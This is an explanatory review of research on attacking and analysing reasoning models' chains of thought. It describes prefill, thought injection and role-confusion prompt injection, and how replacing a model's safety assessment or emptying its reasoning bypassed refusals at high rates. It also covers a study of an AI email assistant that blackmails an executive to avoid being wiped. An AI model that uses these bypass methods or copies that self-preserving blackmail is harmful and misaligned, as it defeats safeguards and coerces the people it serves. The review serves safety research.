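# Attacks on the decisive steps of an AI model's reasoning

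## Reasoning text, roles and ways to interfere with it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its thinking before it gives an answer. The text of that thinking is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In it, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks a result, and sometimes drops the approach and starts again. A decisive step is a sentence in the trace whose presence or absence strongly changes the outcome. The outcome may be the number at the end of a calculation or a refusal to help with a crime.

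Anyone who can insert a decisive step into a model's reasoning trace, or keep one out, gains some control over what the model does next. Researchers use both methods to find out which sentences matter, but attackers can also use them to influence the model.

### How a trace comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, then at position t the model computes P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the probability of each possible token given everything before it. These probabilities depend only on the preceding text and the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training.

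A chat model without reasoning starts its answer at the first token, so it has to choose between refusing and complying right where the request ends and the reply begins (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*). A reasoning model first generates a trace, token by token, just as it does the answer. Each sentence of the trace becomes input for every later sentence and for the answer. If the model writes early on that a set of prices is in dollars when it is in euros, all the later text is generated from input containing that error, and the error will reach the answer unless a later sentence corrects it.

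### One string, divided by role tags

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives a single stream of text, called the context. It contains the operator's instructions, the user's messages, any tool results and the model's own earlier words. Markers in the stream, called role tags, indicate the source of each stretch of text.

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a conversation as a single string. The string starts with a system marker and an instruction to be brief and to use Python for mathematics. A user marker follows, with the question of what 123 × 456 is. Then, after a reasoning marker, the model notes that the user wants the product of two integers and that a Python tool can compute it. The model calls the tool with the expression, the tool returns only the number 56088, and the model writes out the full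 equation after an answer marker. A person looking at the chat may see only the question and the equation, but the model's input when it wrote the equation was the entire string up to that point.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how each tag is supposed to change the model's handling of the text beneath it. Text under the user tag is a request to carry out. Text under the tool tag is outside data, which the model should use but not obey. Text under the reasoning tag is the model's own earlier thinking, whose conclusions it should trust and act on. Without that trust, the model would have to re-derive every conclusion and would gain nothing from having reasoned. The same trust makes the reasoning role the most valuable one for an attacker to imitate.

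The tags began as labels such as "User" and "Assistant", which people typed into their prompts by hand in 2020 when using GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI. This worked because GPT-3's training text included dialogues, so the model would continue one. With ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI's software began inserting the labels as markers that users could not change. Tags for tools and for reasoning were added later, each to meet an immediate engineering need. The set now has to serve as a security boundary, though nobody designed it as one.

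Providers protect the markers themselves. If a customer types one into a message, the provider's software can break it up into ordinary characters so that it no longer works as a marker. Anyone running an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on their own machine can bypass this filter and write any marker anywhere. As Ye and colleagues write, "If you edit the string, you edit the model's reality." Even intact markers don't fully protect a model, because models often infer the source of a passage from how it sounds. Ye and colleagues call this failing role confusion.

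### The agent loop

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to search the web, query a database, run code or send a message. The model writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format, and an application reads the call and runs the tool. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *function calling* guide, the application then sends the model the tool's description, the user's request, the call and the tool's output together. The model responds with another call or an answer.

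Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives an example in which a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. The model reasons that it should multiply first and calls a calculator, which adds the result, 7,500, to the context. The model then reasons again and queries a database, which returns an average of 5,200. It reasons once more, calculates that the revenue is 44% above the average, and answers. In some older configurations, the model can reason only before the first call, so it goes straight from each result to its next action.

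Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* describes the whole loop as a single turn of the model and says the earlier reasoning must still be in the context when each result arrives. Outside text therefore enters partway through the model's reasoning, just before it writes its next thought. If the database had returned 52,000, the model would have continued reasoning from that number. Web pages and emails enter the same way, so whoever wrote them has chosen some of the text on which the next thought depends.

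### Jailbreaks, prefill and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an attempt, usually by the user, to make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a transformation in which the attacker starts from a plain harmful request and either rewrites it or changes the settings under which the system runs.

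Prefill is text placed at the start of the model's turn, which the model continues as if it had written that text itself. In an ordinary use from Anthropic's *Create a Message* documentation, a developer asks a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun and begins the reply with "The best answer is" and an opening bracket, so that the next token will be a letter. In the notation above, the developer fixes the first k tokens as ŷ₁ … ŷₖ, and the model samples the next token from P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ). The model has no separate record of who wrote the first k tokens.

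Attackers exploited this before reasoning models existed. Safety training used to shape mainly the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed this pattern in early Llama and Gemma chat models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. When they planted the opening of a harmful answer instead, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the planted text grew longer. Developers can now train models to stay safe further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a method that nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between 20 and 100 tokens into a response, compared with a standard method.

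In a prompt injection, the model treats untrusted text as a trusted instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, and the victim is then often the user. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to upload a private file. Thought injection is a variant in which the attacker's text reads like the model's own reasoning. It can be used for a jailbreak by the user or an indirect attack on the user.

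### Attack success rate

Nearly every experiment on these attacks reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal according to the study's own test. The test may be a person's judgment, a search for particular words, or another language model's judgment. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers compare these rates far too freely. They say that comparisons of attacks are often like ranking two medical treatments by comparing the two-year survival rate of one with the three-year rate of the other.

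An attack's measured success rate depends on how many tries it gets. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), the largest study of prefill so far, tried 23 strategies in five variants each on every harmful request, which makes 115 attempts per request. With that many independent attempts, an attack that works 2% of the time will work at least once about 90% of the time. Against one reasoning model, Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best single strategy succeeded on about 32% of requests, while an attacker who tried all 23 would have succeeded on 75%. Studies also need a baseline without prefill, because DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful response to 83% of the requests when it was simply asked 115 times.

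Reasoning models make success rates harder to compare because a judge can score the reasoning trace as well as the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted a run as a success if the trace held detailed harmful content, even when the final answer was a refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored only the final answer. This choice can change a result considerably. In one experiment by Illendula and colleagues, 20.8% of the runs that leaked protected customer data leaked it only in the trace. That experiment counted any complete data field that appeared word for word. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers read every transcript and required the agent to carry out a malicious task from start to finish, so the rates from the two experiments are not comparable.

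### Planting, replacing and suppressing a step

There are three ways to interfere with a decisive step. Planting a step means adding a sentence that the model would not have written there. Replacing a step means substituting a sentence with a different meaning for the one the model would have written. Suppressing a step means keeping it from appearing, either by deleting it or by ending the reasoning before the model reaches it. These categories overlap, since a planted claim that a check has already been done may lead the model to skip the check.

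Even a slight replacement can change a model's behavior. Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced the opening sentence of a reasoning trace with a near-paraphrase, and a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs went from consistently complying to consistently refusing.

Struppek and colleagues tested all three operations on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. When they planted generic text at the start of the reasoning, only 25% of requests succeeded with any of the 23 strategies, because the model usually went on to generate a statement that the request was not allowed. The model tends to begin its reasoning about such requests with a short safety assessment. The researchers replaced that assessment with an imitation with the opposite verdict, and this single strategy succeeded on 92.2% of requests. They also suppressed the reasoning by leaving the reasoning stage empty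 and beginning the answer themselves. At least one strategy then succeeded on 99% or more of requests, and the best single strategy succeeded on 92.2%.

Under comparable conditions, replacement and suppression were equally successful, but suppression did more harm to the model's ability to solve problems. Emptying the reasoning stage lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems from 96.2% by between 10 and 54 percentage points, depending on the strategy, while replacing the assessment lowered it by 4.8 points. An attacker who wants facts can therefore do without the reasoning, but one who needs a problem solved has good reason to leave most of it in place. The harmful requests in the study were mainly factual, so its success rates are weak evidence about harder tasks. Suppression also does not always work, as some recent Qwen models largely ignored a marker that closed the reasoning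 early and reasoned anyway.

### Who can do what

Which of these operations a person can perform depends on where their text enters the string or whether they have access to the model itself.

| Access | Plant a step | Replace a step | Suppress a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the user message | Yes, as imitation reasoning inside the message | Only by influence, since the model still writes its own trace | Only by influence, for example by making a check look finished |
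| Writes a document the agent reads | Yes, as imitation reasoning inside a tool result | Only by influence, between one action and the next | Only by influence, as above |
| Can prefill the model's turn | Yes, directly in the reasoning or the answer | Yes, by cutting a trace and writing a new sentence at the cut | Yes, by closing the reasoning stage early, where the model respects this |
| Can alter training data, weights or memory | Yes, so that the model writes the step itself or reads it in stored notes | Yes, through altered examples or records | Yes, by training the step away or deleting the record |

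In theory, the writer of a document has the weakest position. In the agent experiment by Illendula and colleagues, this attacker could not change the system instructions, the model or the software around it, and never communicated directly with the agent. But the attacker knew which model the agent ran on and could collect samples of its reasoning beforehand to copy the style. Such samples are easy to collect from an open-weight model, whereas Anthropic gives customers at most a summary of Claude's reasoning.

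Attackers with access to the weights are in the strongest position, and using that access can take little work. Qi and colleagues took a safety-trained Llama model that gave harmful output on 1.5% of test requests and trained it further on 100 harmful examples. Six small updates to the weights raised the rate to 87.9%. Instead of training the model, an attacker can also remove the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks whether it will refuse.

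Prefill is the easiest position for a provider to take away. Claude models from version 4.6 onward return an error when a request ends with a half-written reply, and Anthropic uses an encrypted copy of each block of reasoning to verify that Claude produced it. Nobody can enforce such rules on someone who has downloaded the weights. The rules also don't affect the positions in the first two rows of the table, because a useful agent has to accept messages and read documents.

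## Finding the steps that decide an answer

The sentence that best predicts a model's answer often did not cause it. When Qwen3-8B screens a job application and writes that the answer is therefore no, it rejects the applicant 99% of the time. But *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that this sentence has almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning has already determined the result. To find a decisive step, researchers have to compare the results with and without the sentence.

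Resampling provides that comparison. Researchers cut a reasoning trace at some sentence, have the model regenerate the rest many times, and look at how the outcomes vary.

### A mathematics trace, one sentence at a time

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied resampling to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and picked 10 that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because a single sentence can do little to change the result on a problem the model always solves. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged about 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, and at every sentence the model generated 100 new continuations, called rollouts.

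One problem asks how many bits the base-16 number 66666 needs in binary. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes three bits, while the other four digits take four bits each. Counting four bits for every digit gives 20, and in the correct trace the model first reaches that answer in sentence 8. The share of rollouts that end correctly falls steadily between sentences 6 and 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal and counting the bits of the result. The conversion gives 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and therefore needs 19 bits. The model then notices the conflict with its earlier 20, repeats the arithmetic, and works out that leading zeros don't count.

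Sentence 13 states a plan, not a result. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in its place in other rollouts. The two that led to the right answer both proposed converting the number as a whole. One of the three that failed started with the binary form of the first digit, which contains the extra zero.

### Counterfactual importance

To put a number on such jumps, Bogdan and colleagues define counterfactual importance. Let Sᵢ be the sentence in question and A the final answer in rollouts that keep it. Let Tᵢ be the sentence the model writes at that point when it has to start again, and A′ the final answer it then reaches. The importance of Sᵢ is

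importance(Sᵢ) = D[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q it is the sum, over all possible answers a, of P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)). It is zero when the two are identical.

For example, suppose the only outcomes are correct and incorrect, and the probability of the correct one is 0.4 without the sentence and 0.8 with it. The divergence is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

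The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ keeps only rollouts whose new sentence differs in meaning from the old one. Otherwise, a rollout with the same decimal conversion in other words would go into the "without" group and make sentence 13 look unimportant. Software turns each sentence into a vector and measures how similar the two vectors' directions are. Pairs with a similarity below 0.8, the median in the data, count as different.

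Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can leave too few rollouts for a reliable estimate. When the preceding text almost determines the next sentence, fewer than 10 of the 100 rollouts may pass. Calculations are more prone to this than plans, because there are fewer ways to continue a sum than to choose an approach.

### Why an early answer gives a different ranking

An older test interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues also ran this test, again 100 times per sentence, and it ranked calculations highest. Resampling instead ranked planning sentences highest, along with sentences that express doubt or go back on an earlier step. The two tests differed in the same way on a second model, built on Llama.

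The two tests differ because a forced answer can only draw on what the trace already contains. Right after sentence 13, the model has chosen a plan but computed nothing new, so forcing an answer there doesn't show the sentence's effect. The forced-answer test instead credits the later arithmetic, which the model was likely to do once it had chosen the plan. Resampling credits sentence 13 because it lets the model carry out the plan before answering.

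Some sentences matter because they make later checks more or less likely. In another trace, the model works out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counts 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so it gets 89 instead of 90. The sentence that added up the fours lowered the chance of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 22 percentage points. A remark that the difference seemed large raised the chance of several later checks by about 25 to 32 points, but none of them caught the error.

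### What one map costs

*Thought Anchors* doesn't report how many tokens it takes to map a trace, but its averages allow a rough estimate. With 144 sentences and 100 rollouts at each, one trace needs about 14,400 rollouts. Rollouts start at points throughout the trace, so on average each generates half its length, or some 2,100 tokens. Mapping one trace therefore takes about 30 million tokens, and all 20 traces take about 600 million. The total would be higher if the rollouts that start just after one sentence didn't also serve as the "without" group for the next.

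Macar and colleagues name the computation required as the main limitation of resampling and consider the method better suited to offline study than to live monitoring. Resampling also involves restarting a model in the middle of its reasoning, which requires prefill access or a copy of the weights.

### Cheaper signals from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for decisive steps in its internal workings. At each token, a language model computes how much to draw on each earlier token. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel, and the 14-billion-parameter model has 1,920 of them.

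Bogdan and colleagues found that most attention heads spread their attention widely, but some, which they call receiver heads, concentrate it on a few earlier sentences. To find them, they averaged each head's attention between tokens to get its attention between sentences, measured how much attention each sentence gets from sentences at least four places later, and looked for heads with a few sharp peaks. Receiver heads attend mostly to sentences about planning, doubt and self-checking, and very little to calculation.

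This resembles the ranking from resampling, but the two methods agree poorly on individual sentences. The rank correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its effect on later sentences averaged only 0.22. Switching the heads off gave modest evidence that they contribute to accuracy. Switching off 512 receiver heads reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off 512 other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37%. With 256 heads off, the difference was only four percentage points. A sentence's position in the trace also affects its receiver-head score.

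Attention suppression is a more direct intervention. The researchers block all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measure how the model's token probabilities change in each later sentence. In the 66666 trace, this connects the doubt in sentence 12 to the later discovery of the conflict between 19 and 20, and to the explanation of that conflict. The results had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart.

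Bogdan and colleagues regard these correlations as substantial, given that the measures capture different things and resampling is noisy. But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ranks, so neither method can replace resampling for finding one decisive sentence. Suppression also puts the model in a condition that never occurs in normal use. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that suppression measures changes in token probabilities at a later sentence's position, which is not quite the same as an effect on that sentence.

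A newer approach identifies important steps from the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, call a step important if removing it stops the model from reaching the right answer. They cut traces from five models down to steps that were still enough for the right answer, which left on average between 18% and 31% of the reasoning. A small classifier trained on the activations at each step could then tell important from removable steps at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, without using anything the model wrote afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading only the text, reached 60% at most. Classifiers using one model's activations could also predict which steps mattered to another model. It is less clear whether they would pick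 out a sentence like number 13, since a step can be necessary for a calculation without changing the direction of the reasoning.

### How rare decisive steps are, and how hard to spot

The divergence in the formula is never negative, so it cannot show whether a sentence helped or hurt. It can also rise when probability moves from one wrong answer to another. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) raises both objections and instead uses a signed measure called advantage, which is the probability of a given outcome after a step minus the probability before it. A step that raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.8 has an advantage of +0.4, and one that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.4 has an advantage of −0.4.

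Under this measure, a step that is necessary for the right answer still has an advantage of zero if the model was certain to take it. For a strong model evaluating a logical expression, working out one part of it may be such a step.

Du and colleagues resampled small Qwen3 models 50 times per step and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it shifted the outcome by more than 10 percentage points. On their main test set, only 1.8% of the smallest model's steps qualified with thinking mode off, and the share was lower with it on. In the thinking model's correct traces, expressions of doubt and calculations were both among the steps most likely to be consequential. The result for doubt agrees with Bogdan and colleagues, but the low rank of calculations in *Thought Anchors* may not hold for every model and measure.

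Reading a trace is a poor way to find these steps. In one geometry problem, the model twice suspected a mistake. The first suspicion, about the problem setup, changed nothing. The second, about the coordinates of a single point, led the model to find a sign error and raised the chance of reaching its eventual answer from about 52% to 94%. The best language model that Du and colleagues used as a judge scored one-ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in their data. Models trained for the task reached about half of the possible score on traces with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on traces with right ones.

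A jump in the success rate can also come from a cap on the length of each continuation, because success will rise once the remaining work fits under the cap. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) compared continuations limited to 1,024 tokens of reasoning with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Across 89 problems and two small models, only one of the 178 problem-model pairs contained a partial trace whose value a fresh attempt could not match. Partial traces did save work, since continuing beat restarting in all nine comparisons where the budgets matched exactly. The objection applies mainly to studies with tight caps, but it is a reason to check how long the continuations could run before calling any sentence a breakthrough.

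### Traces without a decisive step

In some traces, no single sentence decides the answer. Macar and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 traces in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the first sentence of each trace into a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, and had the model finish 100 times at each length. The share of rollouts with the professor's answer usually rose gradually as sentences were added. Part of the effect came from the model expressing less doubt, as the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

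Du and colleagues left their hint in the prompt and found that individual steps stood out even less. They asked a small Qwen3 model to judge who was in the wrong in everyday conflicts. At least one consequential step appeared in 58% of traces without a hint but only 15% of traces with one, because the hint had often settled the answer before the reasoning began. In such cases, searching the trace will not find what decided the answer, since it is in the prompt.

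### Steps that come back

Deleting a sentence doesn't always remove the idea, because the model may write it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues account for this with a measure they call resilience. After removing a sentence, they let the model continue and search the new text for the closest match to the removed sentence. If the match is close enough, they cut the trace there and resample. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds before its content stops reappearing.

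They then revised the importance formula so that it counts only rollouts from which the content has disappeared altogether:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

The original condition covered only the replacement sentence at position i. The new one covers every sentence from there to the end.

Macar and colleagues used both measures on a blackmail scenario adapted from Anthropic. In it, an AI email assistant learns that a company will wipe it at five o'clock and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times. Many traces included statements that the assistant had to survive, which seem to be the motive for the blackmail.

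Those declarations mattered very little. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence, and their revised importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a shift of roughly four percentage points. Sentences that planned the threat had a clearly larger effect. The original formula had given all kinds of sentence similar scores, presumably because deleted ideas kept coming back.

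The result describes what the models wrote and doesn't establish what caused their behavior. The emails announcing the shutdown stayed in the context throughout, so a model could have acted on them without writing that it wanted to survive. Macar and colleagues present the result as a null finding from one scenario and do not claim to have ruled out self-preservation.

### Inserted sentences and the model's own

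An on-policy sentence is one the model could plausibly have written at that point, and an off-policy sentence is one it would not have written there. The distinction matters to both researchers and attackers because many earlier experiments tested reasoning by inserting handwritten sentences.

Macar and colleagues tried to stop models from blackmailing the executive, or exposing the executive to others, by adding sentences to the models' reasoning that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, suggested a pause or otherwise questioned the plan. The off-policy sentences were written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model write many candidates at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

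Off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the final decision, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The researchers also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion to see whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan shift |
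|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled on the spot | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences shifted the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones but affected the final decision far less. This suggests that the model often departed from its original plan and then returned to it. In mathematics, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than its own, so on-policy text does not always have the advantage. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

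Making an inserted sentence probable is not enough either. The researchers had an AI agent write insertions with access to the model's token probabilities, and these still had less effect than resampled sentences.

The researchers first inserted sentences at the five most important positions in each trace. When they repeated the blackmail experiment at random positions, the results were similar. This suggests that a sentence's fit with the model's own reasoning mattered more than its position. But this was a weak test of position, because they had chosen the important positions with the original importance formula, which barely distinguished between kinds of sentence in this scenario.

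### Forking tokens

Some researchers look for decisive points among single tokens, which takes far less compute because one pass through the trace is enough. They use entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ. It is zero when one token is certain and 0.693 when two tokens each have probability 1/2.

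Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics. About half had an entropy below 0.01, which means that one token was almost certain to come next. Only 20% exceeded 0.672, which is close to the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because". The researchers call such tokens forks, since the reasoning can branch there.

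Two experiments support the name. Making the model's choices less random at the forks hurt its results more than doing so elsewhere. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy also scored 11 points higher on the 2025 problems than the same model trained on all tokens. Training on the other 80% made results markedly worse.

But most forks are not planning steps. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identified planning language by collecting phrases that recur across many solutions, such as announcements of a different approach. Most tokens in these phrases had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of all high-entropy tokens were in these phrases. Many of the others reflected a choice between wordings or ways of writing a calculation. Similarly, the most common forks that *Fork-Think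 with Confidence* (2026) reports are variables, digits and operators. On one set of problems, however, 83% of its forking points fell within or right after a key step of the solution.

Entropy can misidentify the decisive steps because it also counts uncertainty that doesn't affect the answer. A model may give "company" and "company's" similar probabilities and reach the same conclusion with either word. The choice of entropy measure also matters. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) proves that ranking tokens by total entropy and ranking them by its content part alone can produce top lists with no token in common.

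In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) deal with the problem by using entropy only to shortlist positions. At each one, they substitute the most likely alternative tokens, let the model finish several times, and keep the position if the final answer changes often enough. Their task was to judge whether two figures in company reports refer to the same fact. One example trace had three such positions, where the model decided what the first figure described, which year the second belonged to, and whether the two were the same.

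## Whether damage to an important step does more harm

Knowing which steps are decisive helps an attacker only if damaging them does more harm than damaging other steps. On ordinary tasks such as mathematics and logic puzzles, there is little evidence that it does. Models usually recover when someone corrupts one step, and few of the experiments choose that step for its importance.

### Damage at fixed points in a model's own trace

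In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata damaged the reasoning traces of nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used only the 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine models had solved. They stopped each trace at the step nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, changed the text, deleted everything after the change, and had the same model continue eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

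Two of the seven changes were harmless in content: a correct step by another model, and a paraphrase of the whole trace up to that point. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were misleading: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a trace on an unrelated topic.

One problem asks for a two-digit number N such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times N. So 500 + N = 9N − 12, and N is 64. The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the same number with a 5 in front. A 14-billion-parameter model rejected this in its next sentence and went back to the wording of the problem. When they inserted a paragraph about slavery in the United States, the model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and carried on. When they inserted an unrelated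 opening about biased training data, it continued on that topic for a few sentences before returning to the problem.

Recovery was close to perfect in most cases. Early damage did more harm than late damage, and the smallest model recovered least often. The two strongest models still recovered more than 99% of the time after five wrong steps in the same trace, with some of their own reasoning between one wrong step and the next.

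The design makes recovery more likely, though. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved every problem, so the problems were easy for the larger models, and Bogdan and colleagues had excluded such problems from their resampling. Von Recum and colleagues also chose steps by position, so the experiment measures damage to a typical step. If only about 2% of steps are consequential, as Du and colleagues found for one small model, five fixed positions will usually miss them.

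Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's damaged trace from the 30% point, and found that the ability of the continuing model mattered far more than the quality of the trace it continued. QwQ-32B solved 97% of the problems when it took over from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, it solved 67%, barely more than the 65% it solved from its own damaged traces.

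### Doubt, style and the cost of recovery

Recovery often begins with an expression of doubt. In undamaged traces, about 15% of sentences questioned the reasoning before them. That share jumped right after most kinds of damage and returned to normal within about five sentences. To test the effect of doubt directly, the researchers added the word "Wait" after the damage on the logic problems. This raised robustness by 20.5 percentage points when the damage was an unrelated opening inserted 10% of the way through the trace. For the other six changes, it added at most about three points.

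The paraphrase did the most consistent harm, although it contained no error. It removed most of the hesitation from the trace, leaving doubt in only 6.8% of sentences, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of theirs. They presumably checked their work less as a result. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the paraphrase changed the whole trace up to the cut, while the other six changes affected only the last step. Still, it suggests that an attacker could suppress a model's self-correction without inserting any false statements.

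Recovery also takes extra tokens. A Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by 53% to 665%, depending on the model. An invented fact lengthened it by 11% to 66% in eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote more than four times as much after every change, even the insertion of a correct step. Its figures probably reflect how it handles an interrupted trace, and they raise the paper's averages. The paraphrase shortened the reasoning in seven models, by 22% to 62%.

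### Errors in a solution the model did not write

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) compared five kinds of damage in 13 models. They gave each model the first part of worked solutions to grade-school word problems and had it finish them. They tested each kind of damage on 100 problems.

| Damage to the supplied solution | Average accuracy without damage | Average accuracy with damage | Largest drop in one model |
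|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in a calculation | 96.4% | 78.4% | 58 points |
| Change of unit | 94.8% | 86.2% | 33 points |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% | 17 points |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% | 15 points |
| Irrelevant extra sentences | 97.8% | 97.4% | 6 points |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives half of the total away. The damaged solution gave the total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27. Given a similar error in another problem, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and recalculated. Wrong results lowered GPT 5.2's accuracy by seven points but did not lower that of Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters lost more than 55 points each.

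The unit result is less secure. Changing the unit doesn't necessarily make the solution wrong, since 240 minutes equals 14,400 seconds, and many of the questions don't specify a unit for the answer. Some of the drop may therefore come from the scoring.

These solutions are much shorter than a reasoning trace, and an intermediate result typically appears once and is used directly in the next line. That may be why a wrong number did so much harm here, whereas von Recum and colleagues found near-perfect recovery. Altering a number that the answer depends on did far more harm than adding sentences it doesn't depend on, so content matters. But leaving out necessary steps lowered scores by only about two points. Most models could work out a missing step, whereas a wrong number gave them a false value to build on.

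A false statement can also do harm when the model doesn't adopt it. In a problem about someone who does five more squats each day, Aravindan and Kejriwal added a remark that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. An 8-billion-parameter Mistral model didn't use that equation, but it reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself grew by five, and answered 60 instead of 45.

### Errors at the beginning

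Early damage did more harm in the experiments on fixed points. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that the first step influences the answer more than any other. Their "first step" is long, running from the start of the trace to the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach.

Researchers sampled 64 traces per question from two small reasoning models on competition mathematics and made the models answer after the first step alone. In the 7-billion-parameter model, full traces reached the correct answer 40 percentage points less often on average when that early answer was wrong. This is only a correlation, and hard questions make both early and final answers more likely to be wrong. But the gap was still 33 to 43 points among questions of similar difficulty.

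The researchers then planted an error in the first step. To make this step, they took the conclusion the model had written after a successful run, which summarizes the whole solution. They removed the sentences that gave the answer away and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They put this text at the start of the reasoning, followed by "Alternatively". Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 71.4% to 37.0% in Qwen3-8B. They describe the change as minor, and it did alter few characters.

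So the model began with an almost complete solution that led to a slightly wrong number, which is much more likely to mislead it than a small mistake in an opening sentence. The experiment also didn't insert the same text later in a trace, so it cannot show that the beginning is the most vulnerable place.

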